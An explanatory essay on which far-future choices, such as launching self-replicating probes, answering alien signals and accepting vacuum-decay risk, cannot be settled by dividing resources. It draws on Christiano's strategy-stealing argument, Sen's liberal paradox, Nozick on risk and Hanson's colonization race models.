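# Choices a civilization can only make together: space expansion, other civilizations and the pace of technology

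## Why dividing resources does not settle everything

A shared choice has one outcome for everybody, whatever each person owns. For example, a country drives on one side of the road, and no driver can buy the right to use a different side. Writers on the long-term future are interested in whether humanity should spread to other stars, how it should treat another civilization, and how fast it should let technology change. Their interest comes largely from work on advanced AI. If AI systems end up doing what their users want, do most of the work and open up the resources of space, people will have an enormous amount to use and no agreement on what to use it for. A popular way around the disagreement is to divide everything up and leave each owner alone, but this doesn't settle the shared choices.

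A party is any person, group, firm or state that holds resources and has a capable AI working for it. Its share is the fraction of all resources that it controls, and a partition is a division of resources into shares, which each owner uses as it decides. An external effect, or externality, is a cost or benefit that one party's action imposes on others without their agreement, such as smoke from a factory. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defines an externality as an effect of a deal on people outside it that the price leaves out. Most external effects are local or partial, and the victims can sue, accept payment or move. In a shared choice, there is nowhere to move to. Shared choices therefore need legitimacy, while private choices such as repainting one's own house do not. Legitimacy is a decision's claim to acceptance by people who opposed it, as when the loser of a fair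 election concedes.

### Why keeping one's share looked like enough

Much of the thinking in terms of shares goes back to an argument that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published in 2019. He called its central premise the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof about board games. The proof applies to two-player games, such as tic-tac-toe, in which both sides have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win, the first player could open with an arbitrary move and then follow that strategy as if moving second. (If it ever calls for a square the player already holds, any other move will do.) Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof depends on the symmetry between the players, so it doesn't work for Go as people normally play it. White gets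 extra points for moving second, and Black can't get those points by copying White's strategy.

Christiano applied the idea to a contest over the long-run future. Suppose unaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals that no human wanted, control 1% of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AI control the other 99%. Suppose also that the humans are split into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much of it, and humanity keeps 99% in expectation. This condition rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long run, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that captures about as much flexible influence. The assumption looks right in simple cases. For example, if an unaligned AI makes money, an aligned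 AI can make money the same way for its human group.

Flexible influence is influence that its holder can decide how to use later. Energy and computing power are flexible in this sense, unlike a galaxy full of paperclips. An AI that wanted only paperclips would know its goal from the first day, while humans would not know theirs. If people had to finish their moral philosophy before they could compete, they would lose. Under the assumption, they can hold on to their share first and take their time working out what to do with it. The assumption also reduces what alignment research has to achieve, because AI must help its owners keep up, but nobody has to write down human values in full beforehand.

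Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and concluded that it wasn't really true but was close enough to act on. The mathematics behind it, by Jessica Taylor, covers unit-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Even there the results need strong conditions, in one case that the coalition already knows the other players' strategies. One of the eleven failures bears directly on dividing up resources, because Christiano doubted that powerful agents would each take a slice of the universe and run it independently. They might trade, care about what happened in each other's slices, or fight. If 99% of agents hold one set of values, and the 1% who hold another threaten to destroy the world unless they get half, the majority cannot copy that strategy.

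### The contest is not zero-sum

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime writer on decision theory, has pressed the point further. The symmetry argument requires that one side's gain is the other's loss, and Wei Dai thinks that the world in general, and technological races in particular, obviously don't work like that. A small game of his brings out the trouble. Two players, A and B, compete, and at most one of them can win. They value the outcomes differently:

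| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first. A can press a button that ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also pass, or surrender and let B win. If A passes, B gets the same options, except that B now has the 60% chance of winning by pressing the button. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

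When B's turn comes, it presses, because pressing gives it 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and passing gives it 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

A has the same button as B and gets it first, so A isn't the weaker player. If A cared as little about B's victory as B does about A's, A would press at once and win six times out of ten. But A would rather see B win than run a large risk that nobody does, while B would take that risk rather than let A win. So no one presses the button and nothing is wasted, but A, the more cautious party, still gets no share.

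Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered that once people have essentially solved alignment, the contest over long-run resources is close to unit-sum, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay (a speculative catastrophe in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys every particle in its path). Wei Dai countered with two more, war and the waste that a race for space might bring. How much these exceptions matter is unsettled, and Greenblatt may be right that there are few of them, but they are exactly the cases in which one party's actions have effects beyond its own share.

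Dividing resources also has a simpler limit, which would remain even if the assumption were perfectly true. The assumption concerns how much each party controls. A party with 3% of all resources can use that share for its own purposes, but the decision to answer an alien signal can't be divided into shares.

### A partition of the reachable universe

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the forecasting scenario AI 2027, published Plan A, a long scenario in which people divide up the stars. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction. Most of the scenario concerns how the United States and China would slow AI development. The material on space is in an epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement because,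 according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team worried that discussing which type of auction decides who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Alexander wrote a little of the scenario's text but isn't one of its named authors.

According to commenters on the Alignment Forum announcement *AI 2040 Plan A*, everyone would receive a ticket worth, in expectation, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which they could keep or sell. The philosopher Toby Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach, with at least 10²¹ stars, so an average ticket would represent two galaxies, or about 100 billion stars. Rules against slavery and torture would apply everywhere. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) suggests that every probe might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that keeps the colony from seizing what belongs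 to others. Other readers report that the team is also considering a waiting period before anyone may sell, and a staged release of the resources, with 10% now, another 10% in a century, another 10% in a millennium and so on.

Most of the argument about this allotment has been over who would end up with how much. If owners can trade tickets for assets on Earth, people who were rich before advanced AI could buy up space, much as a few buyers accumulated the vouchers that ordinary Russians received in the post-Soviet privatizations and sold cheaply. One commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* disagrees, because with so much new capital in everybody's hands, there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. Simon Lermen, in *On owning galaxies* (2026), attributes the whole debate to a lack of imagination, because it assumes that property rights will survive the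 arrival of such AI. These are serious disputes, but they all concern the size of the shares or the odds of keeping them. Even if everyone had a fair and secure share, people would still face the choices they can only make together.

### What division does well

Dividing resources is attractive because it lets people who disagree about nearly everything live apart. One commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* was unhappy to see large parts of the universe go to religious fundamentalists or secular fanatics. Another replied that people used to fight wars over religion all the time, each side certain that the other's victory would be a horror, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals anyone has tried. The obvious alternative is a fight over whose values fill all of space, and anyone who prefers that has to gamble on who will win. Another worry in the same exchange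 is harder to dismiss. An owner could instruct an AI to keep a settlement faithful to one creed, and the practice might spread as believers compete to show their loyalty. Even so, owners who reject the practice keep their own shares, which they could not count on under a single regime with the wrong creed.

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, also make an economic case. They argue that nobody needs to know in advance what the best future looks like if institutions are good at finding out. Prices reveal knowledge that people could never put into words for a planner. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, so the initial division need not last. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous head starts in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib also argue that common ownership weakens the incentive to put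 a resource to use. They accept even first-come ownership, as long as the holdings are clear, individual and of medium size.

If Goldstein and Salib are even roughly right, whatever can be divided cleanly should be divided unless someone gives a reason to decide it jointly. But even in the far future they imagine, not everything is divided. Some planets govern themselves in near isolation, while large regions have agreed to basic constitutional rules, and democratic governments deal with externalities and other market failures.

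### What an allotment leaves open

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill lists questions that anyone allotting space resources would face, and admits he has no good answers. Some are about how to divide the resources, such as whether everyone should get an equal share, whether future people, past people or digital minds count, and what to do about people who place no value on owning a distant star. Any allotment answers these questions, well or badly, but the others on his list remain even after all the resources have been allotted.

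One question that dividing resources does not settle is what the rules should be for contact with an alien civilization. Suppose the owner of an outlying galaxy meets aliens and attacks them, or makes them a promise. The aliens would have little reason to respect how humans had divided up property, and their response could affect everybody.

Another question is whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly. Those beings hold no share and have agreed to nothing, so the usual defense of private property, that the owner harms nobody else, fails for them. Plan A bans slavery and torture, but such a ban is itself a shared choice because it binds every owner, including those who would have drawn the line elsewhere. The line is also hard to draw. A commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A* points out that the supplement itself concedes that working out the precise bounds might take real reflection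 by a superintelligent AI, starting with what counts as a negative experience. One of the scenario's writers replied that AIs might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all such problems, but granted that making them that competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

MacAskill also asks how many star systems should stay as nature reserves. Dividing resources partly helps, since someone who owns two galaxies and loves wilderness can leave them untouched. But it does almost nothing for someone who thinks humanity should alter no more than a tenth of the universe, because the other owners will build on their shares.

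Forethought, the research organization that published MacAskill's essay, has since named three harms that a single settlement could do to all the others even if every star system could defend itself against conquest. They are a wasteful scramble for unclaimed resources, a catastrophe on the scale of vacuum decay, and suffering in astronomical quantities. The chance that any one star system causes such harm may be tiny, but across billions of galaxies, with cultures slowly drifting apart, some will. Vacuum decay may be physically impossible. If it is possible, one owner's experiment could destroy the others, who could not opt out of the risk and would not survive to be compensated.

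The last two questions on MacAskill's list are how to split resources between individual ownership and collective government, and by what process people should decide about the collective part. Owners can't answer these separately, because the size of every share depends on how much is held in common, and a vote produces no result if each party counts it by its own rule. If whoever designs an allotment leaves out the process, MacAskill thinks the default is reasonably likely to be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab the resources holds them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib find that less alarming, because they expect trade to spread the resources around afterwards. That works for galaxies, which owners can resell, but trade does nothing about a probe or signal that the first arrival has already sent.

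## How to tell whether a choice can be divided

A choice divides cleanly if its outcome consists of separate parts, one for each party, and each party's welfare depends only on its own part. Owners can divide galaxies but not a reply to an alien signal. Most questions about the far future are harder to classify than these two.

### The test in symbols

Number the parties from 1 to n. Let Xᵢ stand for everything party i could do with its share, and xᵢ for what it actually does. The outcome is then a list, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). If X is the set of outcomes that can really happen, the choice divides cleanly when two conditions hold:

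- X = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ
- uᵢ(x) = vᵢ(xᵢ) for every party i

The multiplication signs mean that every combination is possible, so nothing one party does with its share rules out anything another might do. In the other condition, uᵢ(x) is party i's welfare under the outcome x, and vᵢ(xᵢ) depends only on party i's own part, so changing any other entry in the list leaves party i no better or worse off. Economists call this property separability.

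If two parties each own a galaxy and care about nothing outside it, the choice between building cities and leaving a galaxy wild passes the test, because all four combinations are possible and neither party minds what the other does. The choice of how large each share should be fails, because the shares have to add up to the whole and two parties can't both have 60%. So the test is useful only after the parties have their shares.

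A choice can meet one condition and fail the other. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) gives a pair of examples. In the first, Edwin and a judge each decide whether to propose to Ann, who can marry one of them or stay single. Some combinations are impossible, because Ann can't marry Edwin if he never proposes. In the second, a smoker decides whether to smoke in a public place and a non-smoker decides whether to permit it. All four combinations are possible, including smoking without permission, but separability fails because the non-smoker still breathes the smoke. Similarly, two neighbors may each be physically able to do as they like on their own land, but that alone doesn't make the choice private.

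### Three ways to fail

Some choices have a single setting for everybody, so the only possible outcomes are lists like (z, z, …, z), in which every party gets the same thing. Examples are a date before which no probe may leave the solar system and a speed limit on technology. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, uses one model of collective choice both for friends picking a restaurant and for a country picking a health policy, since in each case the group has to select one option and its members disagree about which. A choice can be divided if two parties could have different settings at the same time and each still get what it wanted from its own. Settlements could keep different calendars and convert between them, so the choice of a calendar can be divided, even though a common calendar sounds like a single setting.

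One party can settle some other choices for everyone, even though they look individual. Let aᵢ be 1 if party i answers an alien signal and 0 if it stays silent. The aliens receive a reply if max(a₁, …, aₙ) is 1, so one answer is enough even if 99 other parties stay silent. Silence requires every party to hold back. If each party decides for itself, the one most eager to answer therefore decides for all of them.

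Dividing a choice can also fail because people care what happens in other people's shares. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a future in which most people want a utopia that fits common-sense ethics, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way, the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, and both get nearly everything they want. But this only works if the majority doesn't much mind what the utilitarians build. The essay also mentions people who want more galaxy-scale art installations than a rival has. If the rival wants the same thing, no division can satisfy both, because only one of them can have more.

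Taken literally, this last kind of failure would make nearly every choice a shared one, because almost any choice bothers someone. Economists have argued about this problem for more than fifty years, mostly using an example about a sexually explicit book.

### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen set out the problem in a six-page paper. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and there are two people, usually known as Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads the book, or Lewd does, or nobody does. They rank these outcomes as follows:

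| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather see Prude forced to read it.

Suppose society wants to rank the three outcomes by two principles. One is liberty, meaning that each person decides whether he himself reads the book or it goes unread. The other is the Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank it higher. The ranking then goes like this:

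1. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, and that is his decision. So "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
2. Prude would rather leave it unread than read it, and that is his decision. So "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". So by the Pareto principle, "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it".

The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, one of its own principles ranks another outcome higher. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved more generally that no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can both follow the Pareto principle and give each of at least two people the final say over even one pair of outcomes.

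This is a problem for anyone who wants to divide up the universe, because people usually defend division as a way to get both liberty and efficiency. If the owners care about one another's shares, leaving each alone can produce a result that all of them like less than some alternative. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about his own reading, there would be no circle. Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and neither would object. Sen suggested that individual liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices.

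Gibbard (1974), in *A Pareto-consistent libertarian claim*, replied that people can waive their rights. If Prude exercises his right not to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. So Prude has good reason to offer a deal in which he reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Both prefer this to what they would get by exercising their rights, and neither is forced to agree. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes the reformulated claim as consistent with the rest of Sen's conditions. The deal's weak point is enforcement, because Prude would still rather not read the book once he has it, and Lewd can only check by watching him read.

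The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, rejected the idea that a right is a power to place one outcome above another in a social ranking. He argued that people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the outcomes that remain. If someone has the right to live in New York or Massachusetts and picks Massachusetts, nobody should be voting on outcomes in which that person lives in New York. In Sen's example, Prude declines the book, Lewd reads it, and nothing is left to vote on. Nozick accepts this result even though both would have preferred a different one.

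Nozick's reply works well for books. But he assumes that rights are "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise their rights however they choose, which is close to requiring that every combination of choices be possible. A right to answer the aliens and a right to keep humanity silent are not co-possible. So his reply protects choices that are already divisible in this sense, but doesn't show how to divide the others.

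### A gamble with everyone's share

Suppose A, B and C hold 100 units of resources each. A can launch probes early and gain 15 units, with a 10% risk of destroying everything that all three own. These numbers are invented. If A launches, it expects 0.9 × 115 = 103.5 units, while B and C expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 each. If A waits, all three keep their 100 units.

If A cares only about its own expected holdings, it launches. A takes none of B's or C's share, but each of them loses 10 units in expectation. A gains in expectation if the prize is larger than about 11.1 units, while the three parties together gain only if it is larger than about 33.3. With a hundred parties, the group's threshold rises to about 1,111 and A's stays at about 11.1.

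Under the strategy-stealing assumption, B and C would protect themselves by copying A. Suppose they can, and each launch carries its own independent 10% risk:

| Who launches | A expects | B expects | C expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| A | 103.5 | 90 | 90 | 283.5 |
| A and B | 93.2 | 93.2 | 81 | 267.3 |
| All three | 83.8 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 251.5 |

Once A has launched, B does better by launching too, and then so does C. Each party then still holds a third of the total, but expects about 16 units less than if all had waited.

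### Would better rights solve it?

A defender of private ownership can reply that B and C merely lacked a right not to be put at risk. If they had that right, A could not launch without their consent, and each party could go back to managing its own share. More generally, whenever one owner's action harms another, lawmakers can redraw the rights to prevent the harm.

On Earth, dividing choices by drawing boundaries between people's rights often works, but somebody has to draw them. *Property as Coordination Minimization*, an essay in defense of private property, discusses whether a homeowner owns only the dirt and wood or also the quiet, the air and the view. One neighbor thinks owning a house means no loud music at six in the morning, while another thinks it means practicing the drums whenever he likes. The essay proposes settling such disputes at a higher level, such as the neighborhood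 or the city. A commenter, citing the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld, adds that one person's right to act always means that other people have no right to stop it, so redrawing rights can't increase the total. Either A may launch or B and C may prevent it, and whichever rule is chosen binds all three.

Another difficulty, which Nozick raised, is how small a probability of harm can still violate someone's rights. He considered a cutoff based on expected harm, the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. But in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny violates a right, so there is no minimum harm from which to derive the cutoff. He granted that almost any cutoff probability other than 0 or 1 will look arbitrary.

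Neither cutoff is much use. With a cutoff of 1, A can gamble with everybody's existence as long as disaster isn't certain. With a cutoff of 0, hardly anyone can do anything, since even driving a car puts others at some risk. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examined two solutions, a threshold and a duty to compensate, and concluded that the problem seems fatal to such a right unless someone can justify a threshold. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, also thinks an unqualified right would drastically restrict freedom of action. But Steigleder holds that an ethics based on rights can't ignore imposed risks, and looks for criteria to qualify the right.

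Suppose the parties look for a cutoff somewhere in between. A may launch only if the cutoff is 10% or higher. A common cutoff is one setting for everybody, so it fails the test just as a launch date does. Letting each party choose its own cutoff doesn't help, because the most cautious party would then decide for all three.

The remedy matters as much as the cutoff. Nozick listed three possible rules for risky acts, and they give different results here:

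- *Prohibit the act.* A waits.
- *Permit it if the actor compensates those it actually harms.* A launches. If all goes well, A owes nothing, and if it goes badly, nobody is left to pay or be paid.
- *Permit it if the actor compensates everyone it puts at risk.* A waits, because full compensation would cost more than the 15 units it hopes to gain.

Whoever picks the rule has in effect decided whether the probes leave.

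Someone who believes in natural rights could object that people discover rights rather than choose them. That may be true, but Nozick, who was sympathetic to that tradition, couldn't find its line for risk. Until somebody does, the parties need to share a working line. Another objection is that property rules can grow out of custom without a vote. A commenter on the property essay describes David Friedman's argument that people settle on a rule because it stands out, as an even split does when two people divide a dollar. For risk, though, the cutoffs that stand out are 0 and 1. And even without a vote, a custom that everyone must live under is still one outcome for all.

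Gotoh and colleagues treat the assignment of rights as a social choice. In their model, society chooses a rule for making decisions before it knows what people will want, then uses the rule. They prove that a procedure can treat everyone equally, respect unanimous judgments about rules, and still guarantee each person control over purely private matters, even if only one person is a committed libertarian. But the procedure lets a single person's strict preference for a libertarian rule over a non-libertarian one prevail when others disagree, so adopting it already favors liberty. The guarantee also covers only matters that are uncontroversially private, such as the color of one's shirt, and so does not cover A's launch.

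### Sorting a mixed question

Most real questions are partly divisible. A group of friends can choose a restaurant together and then order separate dishes. The economist Farrell, whom Gotoh and colleagues discuss, proposed in 1976 dividing all social choices in a similar way. Outcomes that differ only in someone's private affairs would go in the same group. Society would choose among the groups, and individuals would choose within the chosen group. Farrell admitted that people would fight over how much to leave to individuals, and that no such grouping is possible without value judgments.

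Pollution permits show how a choice can be partly divided. Once a government has capped total emissions, firms can trade permits and each decide how much to pollute. Nozick called a proposal of this kind elegant, but regretted that the total must still be decided centrally. A limit on the total risk from space launches could work the same way, with probe owners free to choose where their probes go and what they build there, so long as those choices have no large effects on others.

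For any new question, the sorting can go in this order:

1. Write down the outcome party by party. If every entry has to be the same, the choice is shared.
2. Imagine one party doing the opposite of all the others. If its act settles the matter for everyone, the choice is shared.
3. Change what one party does and look for anybody who ends up worse off, including beings who own nothing. If the victims can sue, move or accept payment, ordinary property rules may be enough. If they can't, the owner shouldn't decide alone.
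4. If the only complaint is dislike, ask whether the objectors would let others interfere with their own shares on the same grounds. If they wouldn't, leave the matter to its owner.
5. If someone proposes a new right as the solution, find the limit in it that must be the same for everybody. The parties have to settle that limit together.
6. Separate the parts that pass from the parts that fail. Settle the shared parts first, as narrowly as possible, because owners can't plan around a cap or a date they don't yet know.

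## Whether, when and how to expand into space

Expansion into space is partly a shared choice and partly a private one. The spacecraft that matter most are self-replicating probes, which would land in a star system, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. Any party could start the expansion with a single launch, just as any party could answer an alien signal with a single reply. A party that dislikes the idea can stay home, but that won't keep the galaxy untouched if another party launches.

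The starting date works similarly, because whoever is most impatient to expand sets it for everyone. A launch is also very hard to reverse. If a probe left for another galaxy at 99% of the speed of light and its owners changed their minds a century later, a recall signal sent at light speed would need another 9,900 years to catch it. *Space governance*, a problem profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, describes how probes launched in one short burst might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, taking values and institutions from Earth with them.

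That burst may come soon. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI capable of doing research will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the resulting problems, and argue that people can't always leave such problems to later AI systems.

How to expand is mostly a private matter. Owners can pick their own ships, destinations and architecture. The exceptions are how much they spend on getting there first, which dangerous physics experiments they run after arriving, and what kinds of beings they create.

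### The race for unclaimed stars

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what happens if nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so that whoever lands first owns them. In his model a colony grows until it has R units of resources to spend on probes. Each probe costs C units, and A probes must leave for one to survive the trip. The expected number of daughter colonies, before allowing for stars that somebody has already taken, is

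G = R / (C × A).

Suppose G, the number of successors each frontier colony leaves, is 5. Then some colony can launch a little earlier, or send its probes a little farther, and still leave more than one successor. Its descendants pull ahead and claim the next stars. Others can do the same to them, and the pressure stops only when G has fallen to 1. At that point, if one probe in a million survives the crossing, a frontier colony launches a million probes and gets one successor. This can happen even if nobody likes it, because colonists who would rather spend their resources on living well fall behind, and others claim the stars ahead of them.

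In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) compares the race to colonize space to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. His model predicts that colonists would strip whatever supports fast growth and abandon the rest. It assumes that colonists differ in their values, act independently, and have had many generations for selection to work. Hanson says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

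There might not be many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, consider sending a huge number of probes to other galaxies from a single starting point, which leaves selection less time to work. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, then calculated what speed would cost. If a civilization makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes, and converts the rest perfectly into energy to push them, the probes reach a speed of

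v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. The other columns below follow from that formula, ignoring the expansion of the universe for the delay and assuming constant speed for the reach.

| Mass made into probes | Speed | Delay behind light over a billion light-years | Reachable volume, compared with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% of c | 155 million years | 65% |
| 10% | 99.5% of c | 5 million years | 98.5% |
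| 1% | 99.995% of c | 50,000 years | 99.985% |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom row cuts the number of probes to a tenth and brings about 1.5% more of the universe within reach. If probes are scarce, that is a bad trade-off for humanity as a whole. But a party that expects a rival to travel at 99.5% of light speed may accept it anyway, because arriving five million years earlier determines who owns the galaxy.

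Gordon Tullock's standard economic model of contests gives a rough idea of how much could be wasted. Suppose n equal parties compete for a prize worth V, and each wins a fraction equal to its share of the total spending. If party i spends cᵢ and the total is S, its net gain is V × cᵢ/S − cᵢ. When each party spends the amount that is best for it given what the others spend, each spends (n − 1)V/n², for a total of (n − 1)V/n. Two parties therefore spend half the value of the prize and ten parties spend 90% of it, yet each gets the same fraction it would have had if none had spent anything.

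This probably overstates the waste, since it assumes that using more resources always secures a larger fraction. Sandberg points out that interstellar dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely go. Once both sides reach that limit, extra energy gives neither a lead, and if reaching it takes little energy, little is wasted. Forethought calls the size of the loss pretty unclear, which seems right.

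Even a race that uses few resources could upset how resources are divided, though. Sandberg found that when two groups can see each other's plans, the richer one can take everything by aiming at the same targets and using its extra resources to get there faster. A party with 51% of the solar system could end up with all the galaxies outside it. The poorer party can't copy that strategy. It can send faster probes to a few targets, but a rival who notices can do the same, so the poorer party has a reason to launch early and in secret. In a mailing-list exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson (1998, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*) estimated that the resources needed to catch such early starters grow roughly exponentially with their lead. A rule against racing has to be in place before anyone leaves, and a party that slows down on its own loses to those that don't.

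### Disasters that travel at the speed of light

Racing wastes resources, but a disaster that spreads could destroy them all. The usual example is vacuum decay. In modern physics empty space has an energy, which depends on the values of fields such as the Higgs field. The present state might be stable only in the way that a ball in a shallow dip is stable, with a deeper dip nearby. If a small bubble of the lower-energy state formed, its wall would cost energy and its interior would release some. In the simplest version, a bubble of radius r has energy

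E(r) = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε,

where σ is the energy of the wall per unit of area and ε is the energy released per unit of volume. A bubble smaller than 2σ/ε shrinks away. A larger one grows, because the volume term wins, and its wall soon approaches the speed of light. Page (2007), in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, notes that nobody could see such a bubble coming, since it would arrive essentially together with the light that carried news of it.

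Much of this is uncertain. Measurements of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that our vacuum is not the lowest-energy state, but that on its own it would last far longer than the universe has existed. That calculation assumes that no undiscovered particles change the result. Page also wrote about bubbles that form by themselves, and whether anybody could start one on purpose or by accident is a separate question. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years at energies above those of any particle accelerator without destroying the universe. This is reassuring only about conditions that nature has already produced, and a civilization using the whole output of a star might produce others.

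Vacuum decay is one of several ways in which a reckless civilization might destroy itself and everyone else. Forethought refers to a catalogue of such possibilities by Jordan Stone, all of them scientifically uncertain. Some may turn out to be impossible, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

### A hundred billion small risks

Spreading to more planets normally makes a species safer. Suppose each planet has a 1% chance per century of a local catastrophe that kills everyone on it. A single planet then has about a 90% chance of lasting ten centuries. If the species lives on ten planets and the catastrophes are independent, the chance of losing all ten in that time is less than one in ten billion.

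For a disaster that spreads to every system, more settlements mean more danger, since any one of them can start it. Let N be the number of settled systems, p the chance per century that any one of them starts it, and T the number of centuries. The chance that nobody has started it is

(1 − p)^(N×T) ≈ e^(−p×N×T).

If a galaxy has 100 billion settled systems, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing a galaxy-wide catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 90% over one century, 37% over ten, and about 0.005% over a hundred. A lone planet with the same risk would be safe for longer than stars burn. Since ten planets give most of the protection against local catastrophes, the safest number of independent settlements could be much smaller than the number people could build.

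The 37% is the chance that nobody has triggered the disaster, which is not quite the chance that everyone is alive. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so even a disaster spreading at the speed of light would not have reached most systems in a doomed galaxy after ten centuries.

The odds of survival also depend heavily on what "one in a trillion" means. Suppose there is a 99% chance that physics forbids the disaster, and a 1% chance that it is possible and each system has a one-in-ten-billion chance of causing it per century. The average is still one in a trillion, but the chance of getting through ten centuries is about 99%, because the disaster is probably impossible. The 37% applies only if every system runs a real and independent risk. Shared safeguards or values could also link the systems' behavior, so that nearly all behave safely or nearly all fail. A large civilization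 is therefore not necessarily doomed, but if the danger exists at all, a level of safety that would be superb on one planet may be far too low for a galaxy.

### Suffering nobody can stop

An owner's choice to fill a galaxy with miserable beings isn't private, even though it doesn't damage anyone else's share, because the victims own nothing and have agreed to nothing.

Even if this is rare, it could happen on a large scale. If one in a billion of 20 billion galaxies goes this way, that is 20 galaxies, with about a trillion stars in total. Outsiders might offer to pay the owner to stop, but compliance would be hard to check because, as Forethought notes, computers running happy minds probably look much like computers running anything else from far away. If an owner in Andromeda took the payment and cheated, the news would take about two million years to reach the Milky Way. Rescue by force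 might also be impossible, since the owner's defenses against conquest would work against rescuers too.

### What a century of waiting costs

Waiting would allow people to study these dangers before anyone leaves, but the universe is expanding, and every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates the loss at about one part in 5 billion per year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Light that leaves Earth now can eventually reach galaxies within 16.5 billion light-years, and that radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3/16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. This amounts to about three galaxies a year.

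Waiting a century therefore loses about two parts in 100 million, or a few hundred galaxies out of 20 billion. If the wait also lowers the chance of losing everything by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 20 million galaxies in expectation, which is 50,000 times the loss. A reduction of one in 50 million would be enough to break even, and a 0.1-point reduction would justify waiting about five million years. Losses become large only over much longer periods, reaching about 2% after 100 million years and 20% after a billion.

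Waiting might help even people who care only about how far they get. Ord observes that a year's delay doesn't reduce how far ships can get if it makes them faster by one part in 5 billion. Stars keep burning during the delay, but they turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, so the loss is small for anyone who can get energy from matter more efficiently, for instance by dropping it into black holes.

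People who would die waiting have good reason to reject this calculation. It gives no special weight to anyone alive today, and a person who hopes to walk on a planet of another star gains nothing from 20 million galaxies in the far future. Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and reached the same conclusion for anyone who counts all future people equally, but he added that a view concerned only with people who already exist favors speed. One could reply that a ban on leaving the solar system needn't delay medicine, life in orbit or much else that would help the living, which reduces their loss but doesn't remove it. People who discount the future will also disagree with the calculation. At 1% a year, a century's delay removes 63% of the future's value, though at that rate galaxies that take billions of years to reach are already worth practically nothing.

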